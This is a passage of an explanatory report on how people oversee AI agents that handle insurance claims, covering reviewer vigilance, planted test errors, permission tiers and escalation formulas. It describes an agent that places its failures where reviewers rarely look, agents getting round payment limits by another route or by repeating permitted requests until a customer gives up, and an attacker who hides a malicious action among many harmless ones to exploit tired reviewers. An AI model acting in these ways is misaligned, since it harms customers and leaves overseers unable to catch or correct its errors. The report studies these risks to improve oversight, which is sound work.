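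The newer review has an unusual weakness in that AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and used a second AI agent to audit more. They acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics, and that AI models from different families may make similar errors. The review's results closely agree with those of the earlier review, which used almost entirely different studies. This is reassuring but can't rule out such errors.

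Average performance also doesn't fully measure an overseer's value, because some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose a handler wrongly holds up ten payments of 50 euros but stops the agents from wrongly refusing a claim for a burnt-out house. She has added ten errors and removed one, so the process is less accurate, but few people would conclude that the insurer should have left the agents alone. The meta-analyses are good evidence that giving a person the final say doesn't reliably improve ordinary decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about rare, severe errors.

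### The missing evidence on claims handlers

No published experiment seems to measure how often claims handlers or underwriters catch an AI system's errors. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) warns that underwriters may rely too heavily on an agent's recommendations, but its evaluation compared the AI's performance with expert answers on selected cases and did not use records from an insurer's daily work.

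Employees' opinions are easier to find. TechSpot reports that, in an analysis by the job-review site Glassdoor, 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, the highest share of any occupation examined. Many adjusters described AI mistakes that they had to fix. They evidently catch some errors and don't seem to trust AI blindly. But people who post reviews may not be typical, and their reviews can't include errors they didn't notice.

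An insurer has to decide, then, which of the existing results is closest to its own situation. The three experiments with agents gave people quite different jobs:

| Experiment | How common errors were | What people had to do | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted in a session of routine requests | Approve or refuse requests while doing other work | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent errors in a third of tasks, visible ones in another third | Complete a task with the agent and hand it over | 39% |
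| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final experiment | Half of the answers wrong | Judge whether an answer is correct | 54% |

People most often missed the errors that should have been easiest to recognise. They caught more when errors were common and when the researchers asked them directly to look for one. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that these conditions explain the difference. If they do, the two higher rates overstate the share of errors a handler would catch when confirming hundreds of refusals, nearly all of them correct.

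Other differences favour the handler. Unlike the paid testers, she knows the policies, deals with real customers and has her name on the letter, all of which give her reason to be careful. But she can't test a refusal as a programmer tests code, and none of the three experiments followed people through months of the same work. It would be a mistake to use 13.6%, 39% or 54% as a forecast for a claims department. An insurer that counts a handler's approval as proof that a refusal is right makes just as much of a mistake, because it assumes a figure near 100%.

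The insurer can measure its own rate by planting known errors among real cases and stopping them before any letter goes out. It needs to plant a fair number to get a precise estimate. If handlers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate probably lies between 30% and 50%, but if they catch 4 of 10, it could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The planted errors should resemble the agents' real ones, including omissions from summaries, and the insurer should spread them over several months. If handlers come across a planted error in every ten files, they will soon start looking for them, and the result will no longer reflect how they usually work.

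## Why does human vigilance fall, and what restores it?

A claims handler who confirms refusals all day can miss a wrong one for four reasons. Wrong refusals are rare, so she stops expecting them. She tends to accept what the agents propose. Because she took no part in their work, she may not know how they reached a refusal. After a few years of confirming drafts, she may also be worse at deciding claims herself. Researchers have studied these problems mostly in fields other than AI, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

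### Rare errors

People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

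The effect seems to persist among experts doing their jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary breast screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic.

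That comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patient is real. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% versus 27%), though the difference could be due to chance. A real difference would fit the view that people demand more evidence before reporting something they rarely see.

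How often each kind of target appears also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A handler who often sees misread repair quotes may therefore stay alert to them and still overlook a rarer error, such as a lost date.

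Vigilance may fall partly because attention wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and blame mind wandering for most misses of rare targets, as their title indicates (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Habit can also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who nearly always answer "nothing there" can start to give that answer too quickly.

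All of these people were looking at pictures that contained the target. The date missing from the kitchen-floor summary isn't on the handler's screen, so the laboratory miss rates are a poor forecast for her work. But they do give a reason to expect her to check for such omissions less often if they are rare.

### Deferring to the machine

A person with automation bias accepts a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. The handler might read in the customer's message that she was at home in March and still confirm the refusal, assuming the coverage agent had a good reason.

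Mitchell and colleagues connect this with anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A well-written refusal that quotes a policy clause has both features, whether or not the clause applies.

The pathology study and the hiring and lending experiment showed that the size of the bias varies a good deal. Deference is a sensible habit when the machine is nearly always right. But a handler who has learned to defer on ordinary claims needs some signal to stop, which a silent error doesn't provide.

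### Losing track of the process

Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening around them. People doing a task keep this picture up to date, but people who only watch become passive and have to rebuild it when something goes wrong. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, which Endsley and Kiris examined in 1995. The pilots of Flight 447, who suddenly had to take over, are an extreme example.

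For AI agents, the evidence is mainly what users report. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu with developers who became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and found even simple problems hard to fix. Interviews can't show how large the loss is or how quickly it sets in. A handler who receives a disputed claim after the agents have taken forty steps is in much the same position as these developers, because she has to reconstruct the history before she can judge the claim.

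### Losing the skill

Bainbridge's 1983 paper on control rooms described an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as the system does more, but they must still take over in the cases it can't handle, which are often the hardest.

The most direct evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection system.

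| Examinations without AI | Number | With an adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in detection had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* explains that a fall of that size would matter to patients because higher detection lowers the risk of later cancer and death.

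However, the study was observational. It didn't randomly assign doctors or patients to AI exposure, and it had no comparison group of centres without AI. The season or the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. For example, doctors might have begun to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest without any loss of skill. Detection was still lower after exposure when the researchers adjusted for several factors, but adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The review found no other direct evidence of this kind, so the result is best treated as an early warning.

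Newcomers, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. An insurer whose new handlers only confirm drafts will eventually run out of people who have decided claims themselves.

### Why a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee

Improving an agent strengthens all four mechanisms. Its errors become rarer, accepting its suggestions becomes more reasonable, and the overseer has less reason to take part or practise. She therefore tends to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

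Customers aren't necessarily worse off, because the number of wrong refusals that reach them depends on both how many the agents draft and what share the handler misses. The figures below are only illustrative. The miss rates come from the mammography study, and the rest are invented.

| Per 1,000 refusals | Wrong refusals drafted | Share missed | Caught | Reach the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
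| Original agents | 100 | 12% | 88 | 12 |
| Errors halved | 50 | 30% | 35 | 15 |
| Errors cut by nine tenths | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

A modest improvement makes the result worse here, because the handler's attention falls by more than the agents improve. After a large improvement, fewer customers would receive a wrong refusal than at the start, even if she missed all ten errors in the last row. But the insurer now pays for about 143 reviews for each error she catches, compared with 11 originally. The insurer would be mistaken to keep relying on her as a strong safeguard, particularly if it has given the agents larger claims because she is there.

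### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms in a broader argument, published in August 2026, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer." They hold that the way companies now build and deploy AI agents itself harms oversight. Users have to do their own work while also approving the agent's steps, following its plan and anticipating harm. The products show them a great deal about the agent's processing but give them little help in staying alert.

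Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next user less careful. An agent that could predict what people are unlikely to inspect might even confine its failures to those places. They present the loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened in a particular product.

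One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a long plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This explains why adapting would be hard, but not whether people will manage it. The evidence so far is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, but experience with agents didn't noticeably help people correct silent errors.

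Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools, explanations and logs can help solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation can be wrong or anchor the overseer's judgment, and that no screen can make up for an exhausting shift or an overseer's lack of expertise. The redesigned display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports their caution, since it raised confidence more than accuracy.

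Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that training can align agents with human aims well enough to make vigilant oversight unnecessary, as others expect, and that current rules require oversight anyway. Training on people's preferences may not help, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers, including ones that make them less sceptical.

The case that vigilance falls is weakest in its evidence about agents specifically. Much of that evidence comes from older automation, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and users' own accounts of boredom and lost attention. Together these make a decline plausible, but to measure one, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and count the errors they miss.

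### Planting errors to keep people alert

The previous section treated planted errors as a way to measure how many errors handlers catch, but they may also help handlers catch more. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener at once if they have spotted it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

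In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Planting 50 more displays that always contained one, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets that the students found. In a later experiment with 32 people, where a T or an O could appear, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms didn't increase.

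The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at items resembling the target they had met most often, without inspecting more of the display. An insurer that plants only misread repair quotes should therefore expect little help in catching lost dates.

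Planted errors also have to be frequent enough to change what people expect. In the first experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and a further experiment suggested that the benefit came from this change in expectation rather than from the feedback alone. When planted errors are used for measurement, however, they must be rare enough that handlers work as usual. An insurer could plant errors often in most weeks and measure its ordinary catch rate in separate periods with fewer planted errors.

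The experiment added one extra case for every five real ones. At that rate, a handler with 300 refusals a day would also get 60 invented ones, which would take half an hour at 30 seconds each. Somebody also has to prepare the invented cases and make sure no letters go out for them. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, numbers and medical histories for their planted mammograms and block any official report.

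Alternatives have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also raised false alarms, unlike the planted targets in Becker and colleagues' experiments. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at made no difference. An insurer that only disables the "confirm" button for ten seconds is therefore probably slowing its handlers down without making them more vigilant.

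The main alternative to planted cases is to have two people read each case, although studies disagree about whether this reduces the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity, the share of targets that people find, compared with double reading. But a second reader doubles the reviewing time, so planted cases could still be the better choice if they work about as well.

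All of this evidence comes from studies of people searching images. No published study seems to have tested whether planting errors keeps people who oversee AI agents alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving overseers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge employees' performance.

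### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer can record a decision before the software shows what the agent proposed. This addresses anchoring and leaves a record of where the reviewer and the agent disagreed. Mitchell and colleagues base the idea on experiments with cognitive forcing, their term for interventions that make people think analytically when they decide. In those experiments, these interventions reduced overreliance on AI advice, but users seemed to like them less.

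These experiments concerned AI advice on single decisions, and the benefit they found has not been shown for work done by agents. It may not carry over when a person relies on an agent's summary. In the claims case, the intake agent's summary omits the date, so a handler who forms her first judgment from it will also refuse the claim. Her judgment is independent only if she works from the customer's message and the policy.

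This makes the method slow. If deciding a refusal from the original documents takes ten minutes, a handler who now spends 30 seconds on each will need twenty times as long. In a quicker version, she would answer one factual question before seeing the draft, such as whether anyone was living in the flat on the day of the leak, with a link to the customer's message. This might take a minute or two, but it only works for errors that someone has thought to ask about. Few insurers could afford the full version for every refusal, so its value depends on which cases they choose for it.

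### Breaks, rotation and unaided practice

Limits on workload are meant to keep overseers from approving things because they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts shared among several people, and rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work. Helpfully, these measures don't rely on overseers noticing that they have stopped paying attention.

The evidence that breaks and task rotation help people overseeing AI agents is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and Dewis and colleagues' findings on mind wandering are consistent with this, but neither study tested whether a break or a change of task restores attention. The drawbacks are easier to estimate. A ten-minute break each hour reduces a handler's reviewing time by about 17%. Rotation loses less productive time if the other task is useful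 work, but it requires handlers who are competent at more than one job.

Unaided practice is meant to preserve the skill itself. A handler might decide some claims from start to finish without seeing anything the agents produced. Half a day a month would take roughly 2.5% of her working time, and the insurer would also bear any losses from those claims taking longer.

Nobody appears to have shown how much practice is enough to maintain a skill, and the colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that a small amount is. The 19 doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in the three months after its introduction, an average of about eleven each per month. If their skill really declined, it did so despite that practice. The study didn't compare different amounts, so more might have helped. Skill at claims handling may also fade at a different rate from a skill that depends on eye and hand.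 Even so, an insurer that schedules practice should test its handlers' unaided decisions from time to time to check that the practice is enough.

### Changing the interface

The October 2026 study by Faas and colleagues followed overseers for longer than any of the experiments with agents. Its eight university tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations for three months alongside their normal teaching. One researcher attended their twelve weekly meetings. The tutors also discussed the task in two workshops, after six and twelve weeks, and answered four questionnaires.

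In the first workshop, the tutors described the task as tiring, boring and tedious, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They had enough freedom and mostly found the workload manageable, but they complained that the conversations were repetitive, that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, and that they had little contact with the students they were supposed to help.

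The researchers introduced six changes in week 9, which left about three weeks to try them.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them choose conversations by features such as length | Among the most valued changes; made the work less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Put a conversation and comment on a page for all tutors | Created a sense of community |
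| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their own reviews | Welcome, but they wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Let them set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let them write to the student concerned | Allowed more targeted corrections, but students couldn't reply |
| Change to the assistant | Revised its instructions using the tutors' comments | Made the purpose clearer, but they wanted continuous updates |

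In the questionnaires, ratings of mastery, the tutors' sense of being competent and effective, rose for all but one tutor, whose rating stayed the same. Although the tutors praised peer sharing, all but one rated the task as no more connected to other people than before, or less so. Ratings of the work's tolerability fell somewhat, perhaps because the end of term was busy. With eight people and no comparison group, the study can't establish whether the changes caused any of these shifts.

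The study also measured how the work felt, not how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, and one could improve while the other worsened. A filter that lets people choose the most interesting conversations may keep them engaged while dull ones that also contain errors go unread. A claims handler with the same freedom might avoid routine refusals like the one for the kitchen floor. Faas and colleagues don't report how much time each change saved or added, but someone has to write the comments in the inbox, and someone has to collect them and use them to revise the assistant.

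The study is only suggestive about AI agents, because its assistant held conversations with students and didn't carry out long tasks through other software. Its most transferable finding may be that better screens can reveal disagreements about how an assistant should behave, but somebody in charge still has to settle them. One tutor noticed having objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another, and several asked for a common standard. Similarly, if an insurer hasn't decided how its AI agents should treat a flat that was empty for part of the winter, its handlers have no fixed standard for calling a refusal wrong, however alert they are.

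## Which decisions should people review, and how many?

If an insurer can pay for 500 hours of careful reading a month and receives 10,000 claims, it can spend three minutes on every claim or half an hour on each of a tenth of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) favours the second option because a fixed staff has less attention for each case if it reviews everything. Its author calls this a design claim and has not measured the benefit. It fits the evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare, since a well-chosen tenth should contain a higher proportion of errors.

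### What agents may do without asking

Some actions need no reviewer because little can go wrong, and others because no agent should have the power to take them. An insurer can sort actions by how much they could cost, whether anyone can undo them, and whether they go against the customer. For a home claim, the result might look like this:

| Permission | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Read the policy, ask for a photograph, pay up to 500 euros | A mistake is cheap or easy to put right, and the customer doesn't lose |
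| After approval | Refuse or reduce a claim, pay more than 500 euros, report suspected fraud | A mistake is expensive, hard to undo or harmful to the customer |
| Never | Delete the customer's original message, raise its own limits, approve its own request | The action would destroy evidence or remove a control |

Zhu and Cai similarly grade an agent's authority, from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly. They would widen that authority only where there is evidence that the agent's powers are limited, that someone or something detects its failures, and that the organisation can recover from them.

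They also identify two ways around such a list. First, an agent could repeat a permitted action, such as asking a customer for documents, twelve times, until the customer gives up on the claim even though nobody refused it. Second, an agent could take the same action by another route. If the direct connection to the payment system blocks amounts above 500 euros, but the agent can also use the clerks' on-screen form, the limit has to apply there too.

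Permissions should expire as well. An agent that the insurer cleared in January to pay storm claims may still have that permission in July, after the policy wording has changed. Zhu and Cai recommend explicit conditions for renewing and revoking any authority that outlasts a single task.

Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the agent may be ready to take them alone. Relying on this is risky because repeated approval, like a low override rate, may only mean that handlers have stopped checking. Before moving an action into the first tier, an insurer should have experienced staff decide a sample of cases from scratch and compare their decisions with the agent's.

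### Paying automatically, refusing only by hand

Under the asymmetric rule, agents may pay a claim but only a person may refuse one, because wrong payments and wrong refusals harm different people. The insurer can spread the loss from a wrong payment of 450 euros across all its customers, but a wrong refusal leaves one household with a ruined floor and the job of proving the insurer wrong.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* notes that patients appeal only a small fraction of refusals. It also cites a study of Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public health programme for older people, in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. The 82% can't be read as the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But an insurer that waits for complaints will never hear about many of its mistakes.

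The rule needs to cover reductions and delays as well as refusals. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) describes a procedural injury that arises when an insurer denies, reduces or delays a claim without meaningful human review or an adequate explanation. An agent that can't refuse the kitchen-floor claim could still offer 200 euros instead of 450, or leave the file open for months. Under a sensible version of the rule, a person would therefore also review every reduction and every claim still undecided after a set number of days.

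Automatic payment can lead to overpayment and fraud. Once people learn that agents pay up to 500 euros without a person looking, some will claim 490. False evidence is also getting easier to make. TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* reports an analysis by the insurer Zurich and the software company Quantexa that found AI-made evidence in one in five fake claims. According to LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*, the British insurer Aviva identified more than 18,400 suspect claims that year. They averaged about £12,700 each, far above the 500-euro limit. That could mean fraudsters prefer larger claims, or only that insurers look harder at them. Neither set of figures shows how much automatic payment adds to fraud.

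A less visible problem is that software can determine which cases human reviewers see. US health insurers say that their AI never denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners accepts that this is technically true but says the technology determines "which cases enter the denial risk pathway". The software approves the simple requests, so physicians now examine cases it has already marked as doubtful instead of a random sample of approvals. Sutter has an interest in the dispute because her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who want insurers to pay, but her point about selection still stands. A claims handler who sees only proposed refusals has a reason to expect something wrong in each file, and that expectation may lead her to find it.

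### When a review is worth its cost

Between the actions that always need approval and those that never do, an insurer needs a rule for choosing cases. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the agents' decision is wrong,
- *L* the loss if a wrong decision takes effect,
- *d* the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects the error, and
- *c* the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the insurer pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The second amount is smaller when:

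*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose a review costs 15 euros, which is half an hour at 30 euros an hour. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors and a wrong decision costs 500 euros, the review is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 15 ÷ (500 × 0.7), or about 4.3%. The threshold changes a good deal with the loss and with the reviewer:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Reviewer catches 20% | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches every error |
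|---|---|---|---|
| 500 euros | 15% | 4.3% | 3% |
| 5,000 euros | 1.5% | 0.43% | 0.3% |
| 200,000 euros | 0.038% | 0.011% | 0.0075% |

For a burnt-out house, a person should review the decision even if the agents are wrong only once in 9,000 cases. Reading across a row shows that a weaker reviewer should receive fewer cases, because each of her reviews prevents less harm and costs just as much. Under the formula, the first response to missed errors should be to improve each review, although many managers would respond by adding more.

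*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. A person should check a field when its chance of being correct is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that the field is still wrong after the check. With the figures above, *r* at the threshold is 4.3% × 0.3, or about 1.3%, and *c*/*L* is 3%, which add up to the same 4.3%. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields with different losses, costs and reviewers, and it acknowledges that a practical version may have to allow for delays and for mistakes that reviewers introduce.

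If a reviewer overturns 1% of correct decisions, and each of these mistakes also costs 500 euros, the threshold rises from 4.3% to about 5.6%.

The choice of *L* matters more than any of these refinements. *L* has to include the customer's loss. If an insurer counts only its own money, *L* for a wrong refusal will be close to zero, because few customers appeal, and the formula will lead it to review no refusals. Some harms, such as a family's months in a damp flat, still have no obvious price, which is a good reason to keep the asymmetric rule as a fixed requirement alongside the formula. The formula doesn't apply where the law requires a human decision.

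For small payments, the formula shows what the asymmetric rule costs. If the insurer would lose the full 450 euros by paying a fraudulent claim, a 15-euro review that catches 70% of frauds pays for itself only when more than about 4.8% of such claims are fraudulent. Below that level, letting the agents pay without review is cheaper. But fraudsters adapt to whatever gets paid, so the insurer would have to keep measuring the fraud rate. It could also limit automatic payments to any one customer or bank account.

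The formula also treats every claim separately, although an agent can repeat one mistake many times. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that reads a misleading web page and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. In their model, the expected harm of an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If that harm starts at roughly a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest arrangement leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If it starts at four fifths, the cheapest arrangement leaves only 8% unreviewed. They stress that nobody has estimated the model's parameters for a real system, and the model assumes that a reviewed action does no harm, although reviewers can miss errors. In practice, the model implies that *L* should include the further claims that the same error will affect before anyone notices.

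### From reject rules to learning to defer

The escalation formula is a version of Chow's reject rule, a much older idea from pattern recognition. Under this rule, a classifier gives no answer when its best answer isn't likely enough to be right. The cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of cut-off for agents built on language models. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If *c* is 15 euros and *L* is 500 euros, the cut-off is 97%. This matches the last column of the table above because the paper treats the human's answer as correct by definition.

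Both rules depend only on how likely the machine is to be wrong. *Learning to defer* methods also account for how likely the person is to be wrong. Suppose agents misjudge 20% of water-damage claims and handlers misjudge 25%, while agents misjudge 10% of storm-damage claims and handlers 1%. A rule based on the agents' doubt would send handlers the water claims, where they make more errors than the agents. A system trained on records of both would send them the storm claims. Training it requires many answers from experts, which is expensive, although *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests that a good deferral rule can be trained with substantially fewer.

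*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the queue for expert review in the cost of escalation. Its system counts both the cost of reviewing a question and the extra waiting this causes for later questions, so the confidence level below which it escalates falls as the backlog grows. If an error costs 500 euros and escalation costs 15 on a quiet day, the system escalates any answer less than 97% likely to be right. If the backlog raises the full cost of escalation to 40 euros, the cut-off falls to 92%.

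In tests with Qwen language models on mathematical and medical questions, taking account of the queue made a large difference when experts worked more slowly than questions could arrive. The tests assumed that experts always answer correctly. The mathematics also leaves out fairness, since a claim with a 5% chance of error would get a human review on Tuesday but not after Saturday's storm. That may be tolerable for small payments but would be hard to defend for refusals.

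Escalation can still send people about half of all cases. *READY or Not* (2026) compared policies on a benchmark where models had to answer yes, no or indeterminate (for instance, when data were missing or the medical facts were ambiguous). Policies that relied on a confidence signal alone sent people 53.0% of cases, on average. Policies that also sent every indeterminate answer, however confident the model was, sent 48.9%, although the researchers had expected this cruder rule to waste reviewers' time. The share depends on the accuracy required, so an insurer's could be far lower or higher, but anyone who promises to automate 90% of decisions should have to show the error rate at that level of automation.

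### Errors that look certain

All these rules need the true chance of error, but the software has only an estimate. Working from the faulty summary, the coverage agent might reasonably report that it is 99% sure of the kitchen-floor refusal. The formula then values a review at 0.01 × 500 × 0.7, or 3.50 euros, far below the 15 euros it costs. If the agents are wrong about 30% of claims from partly empty flats, a review is worth 105 euros. Under the formula, the refusal would go out without anyone reading the customer's message. Only the asymmetric rule, which ignores confidence, would stop it.

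DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this weakness in eight models from four families, using records of human decisions such as loan approvals, hotel bookings and content moderation. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%, while their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%.

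An average can also hide errors in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated overall, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. Yet it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some online comments. The models also differed in how readily they asked for help. GPT-5-mini tended to act once it was about 53% likely to be right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to escalate until it was about 91% likely to be right. Newer models have since replaced these, but an insurer that upgrades its agents should expect these thresholds to change and test them again.

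When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, and gave it more room to reason, the share of its escalation decisions that minimised cost rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Another model, trained to work through the calculation, reached nearly 100%. However, that model had been given its accuracy on each type of case. When the researchers withheld those figures, its score fell to about 84% because it made up its own. An insurer can therefore teach an agent the arithmetic fairly easily, but the insurer has to find the error rates itself.

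The best place to find them is the insurer's own checked claims. If experienced staff have decided 400 claims from partly empty flats afresh and found that the agents got 120 wrong, then *p* for the next such claim is about 30%, whatever confidence the agent reports. Fixed triggers also help catch wrong answers that look certain. An insurer might escalate every claim that depends on a clause it introduced in the last three months, or every claim in which two agents' findings rest on the same sentence of a summary. Agreement among repeated answers from one model is a weaker signal, as Saketos and colleagues point out, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

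### Ten thousand claims

Suppose an insurer's AI agents decide 10,000 claims in a month and get 300 wrong. The insurer could have handlers look quickly at every claim, or select 1,000 claims that contain 60% of the errors and have handlers review each one properly.

| | Quick review of every claim | Longer review of selected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims among them | 300 | 180 |
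| Time per claim | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Share of those errors caught | 20% | 70% |
| Total time | 1,000 hours | 500 hours |
| Errors caught | 60 | 126 |
| Time per error caught | 16.7 hours | 4 hours |
| Errors that take effect | 240 | 174 |

Selective review, which spends longer on each decision, catches more than twice as many errors as quick review in half the total time. If reviewers cost 30 euros an hour and each missed error costs 500 euros, quick review costs 30,000 euros and prevents 30,000 euros in losses, while selective review costs 15,000 euros and prevents 63,000 euros in losses.

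The result depends on figures chosen for the example. Reviewing everything would catch more errors than selective review only if handlers detected over 42% of them in six minutes (126 ÷ 300). The 20% in the table is close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, though claims handlers could well do better. The 70% for a longer review is more optimistic than the 54% in the experiment on judging an agent's finished answers. At 54%, selective review would still catch 97 errors, and it would catch more than reviewing everything until the detection rate for longer reviews fell to 33%.

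The insurer also has to select the right claims for review. A random tenth would contain 30 errors, of which handlers would catch 21, fewer than the 60 they catch by quickly reviewing everything. To beat 60, the selected tenth must contain at least 29% of all the errors, nearly three times the share in a random tenth. This is harder to achieve when agents are confident in their errors. The 1,000 reviewed claims must also include every proposed refusal, so if the agents propose 600 refusals, only 400 places remain for doubtful payments.

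Of the 174 errors that take effect, handlers review but miss 54, and they never see the other 120. Those 120 are scattered among 9,000 other claims. Escalating all of these claims for a half-hour review would cost more than it saves, because only 1.3% are wrong, well below the 4.3% threshold.

Escalating more actions can also make the existing reviews worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a simulated reviewer checks 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be difficult. The reviewer is fully reliable until it reaches its capacity, a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the safest policy escalated 72% of actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 39%. With a capacity of ten, the safest policy escalated 64% of actions.

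This result follows from the kind of fatigue Turan assumed and, as he says, is not a finding about real people. The high escalation rates also reflect unusually hard cases. But the simulation does show how someone could exploit a tired reviewer. When the policy escalated 88% of routine actions, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. The attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any success when the policy escalated only 26%. A fraud ring might try the same thing by sending an insurer dozens of odd but honest-looking small claims just before a large false one.

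### Checking the claims nobody checked

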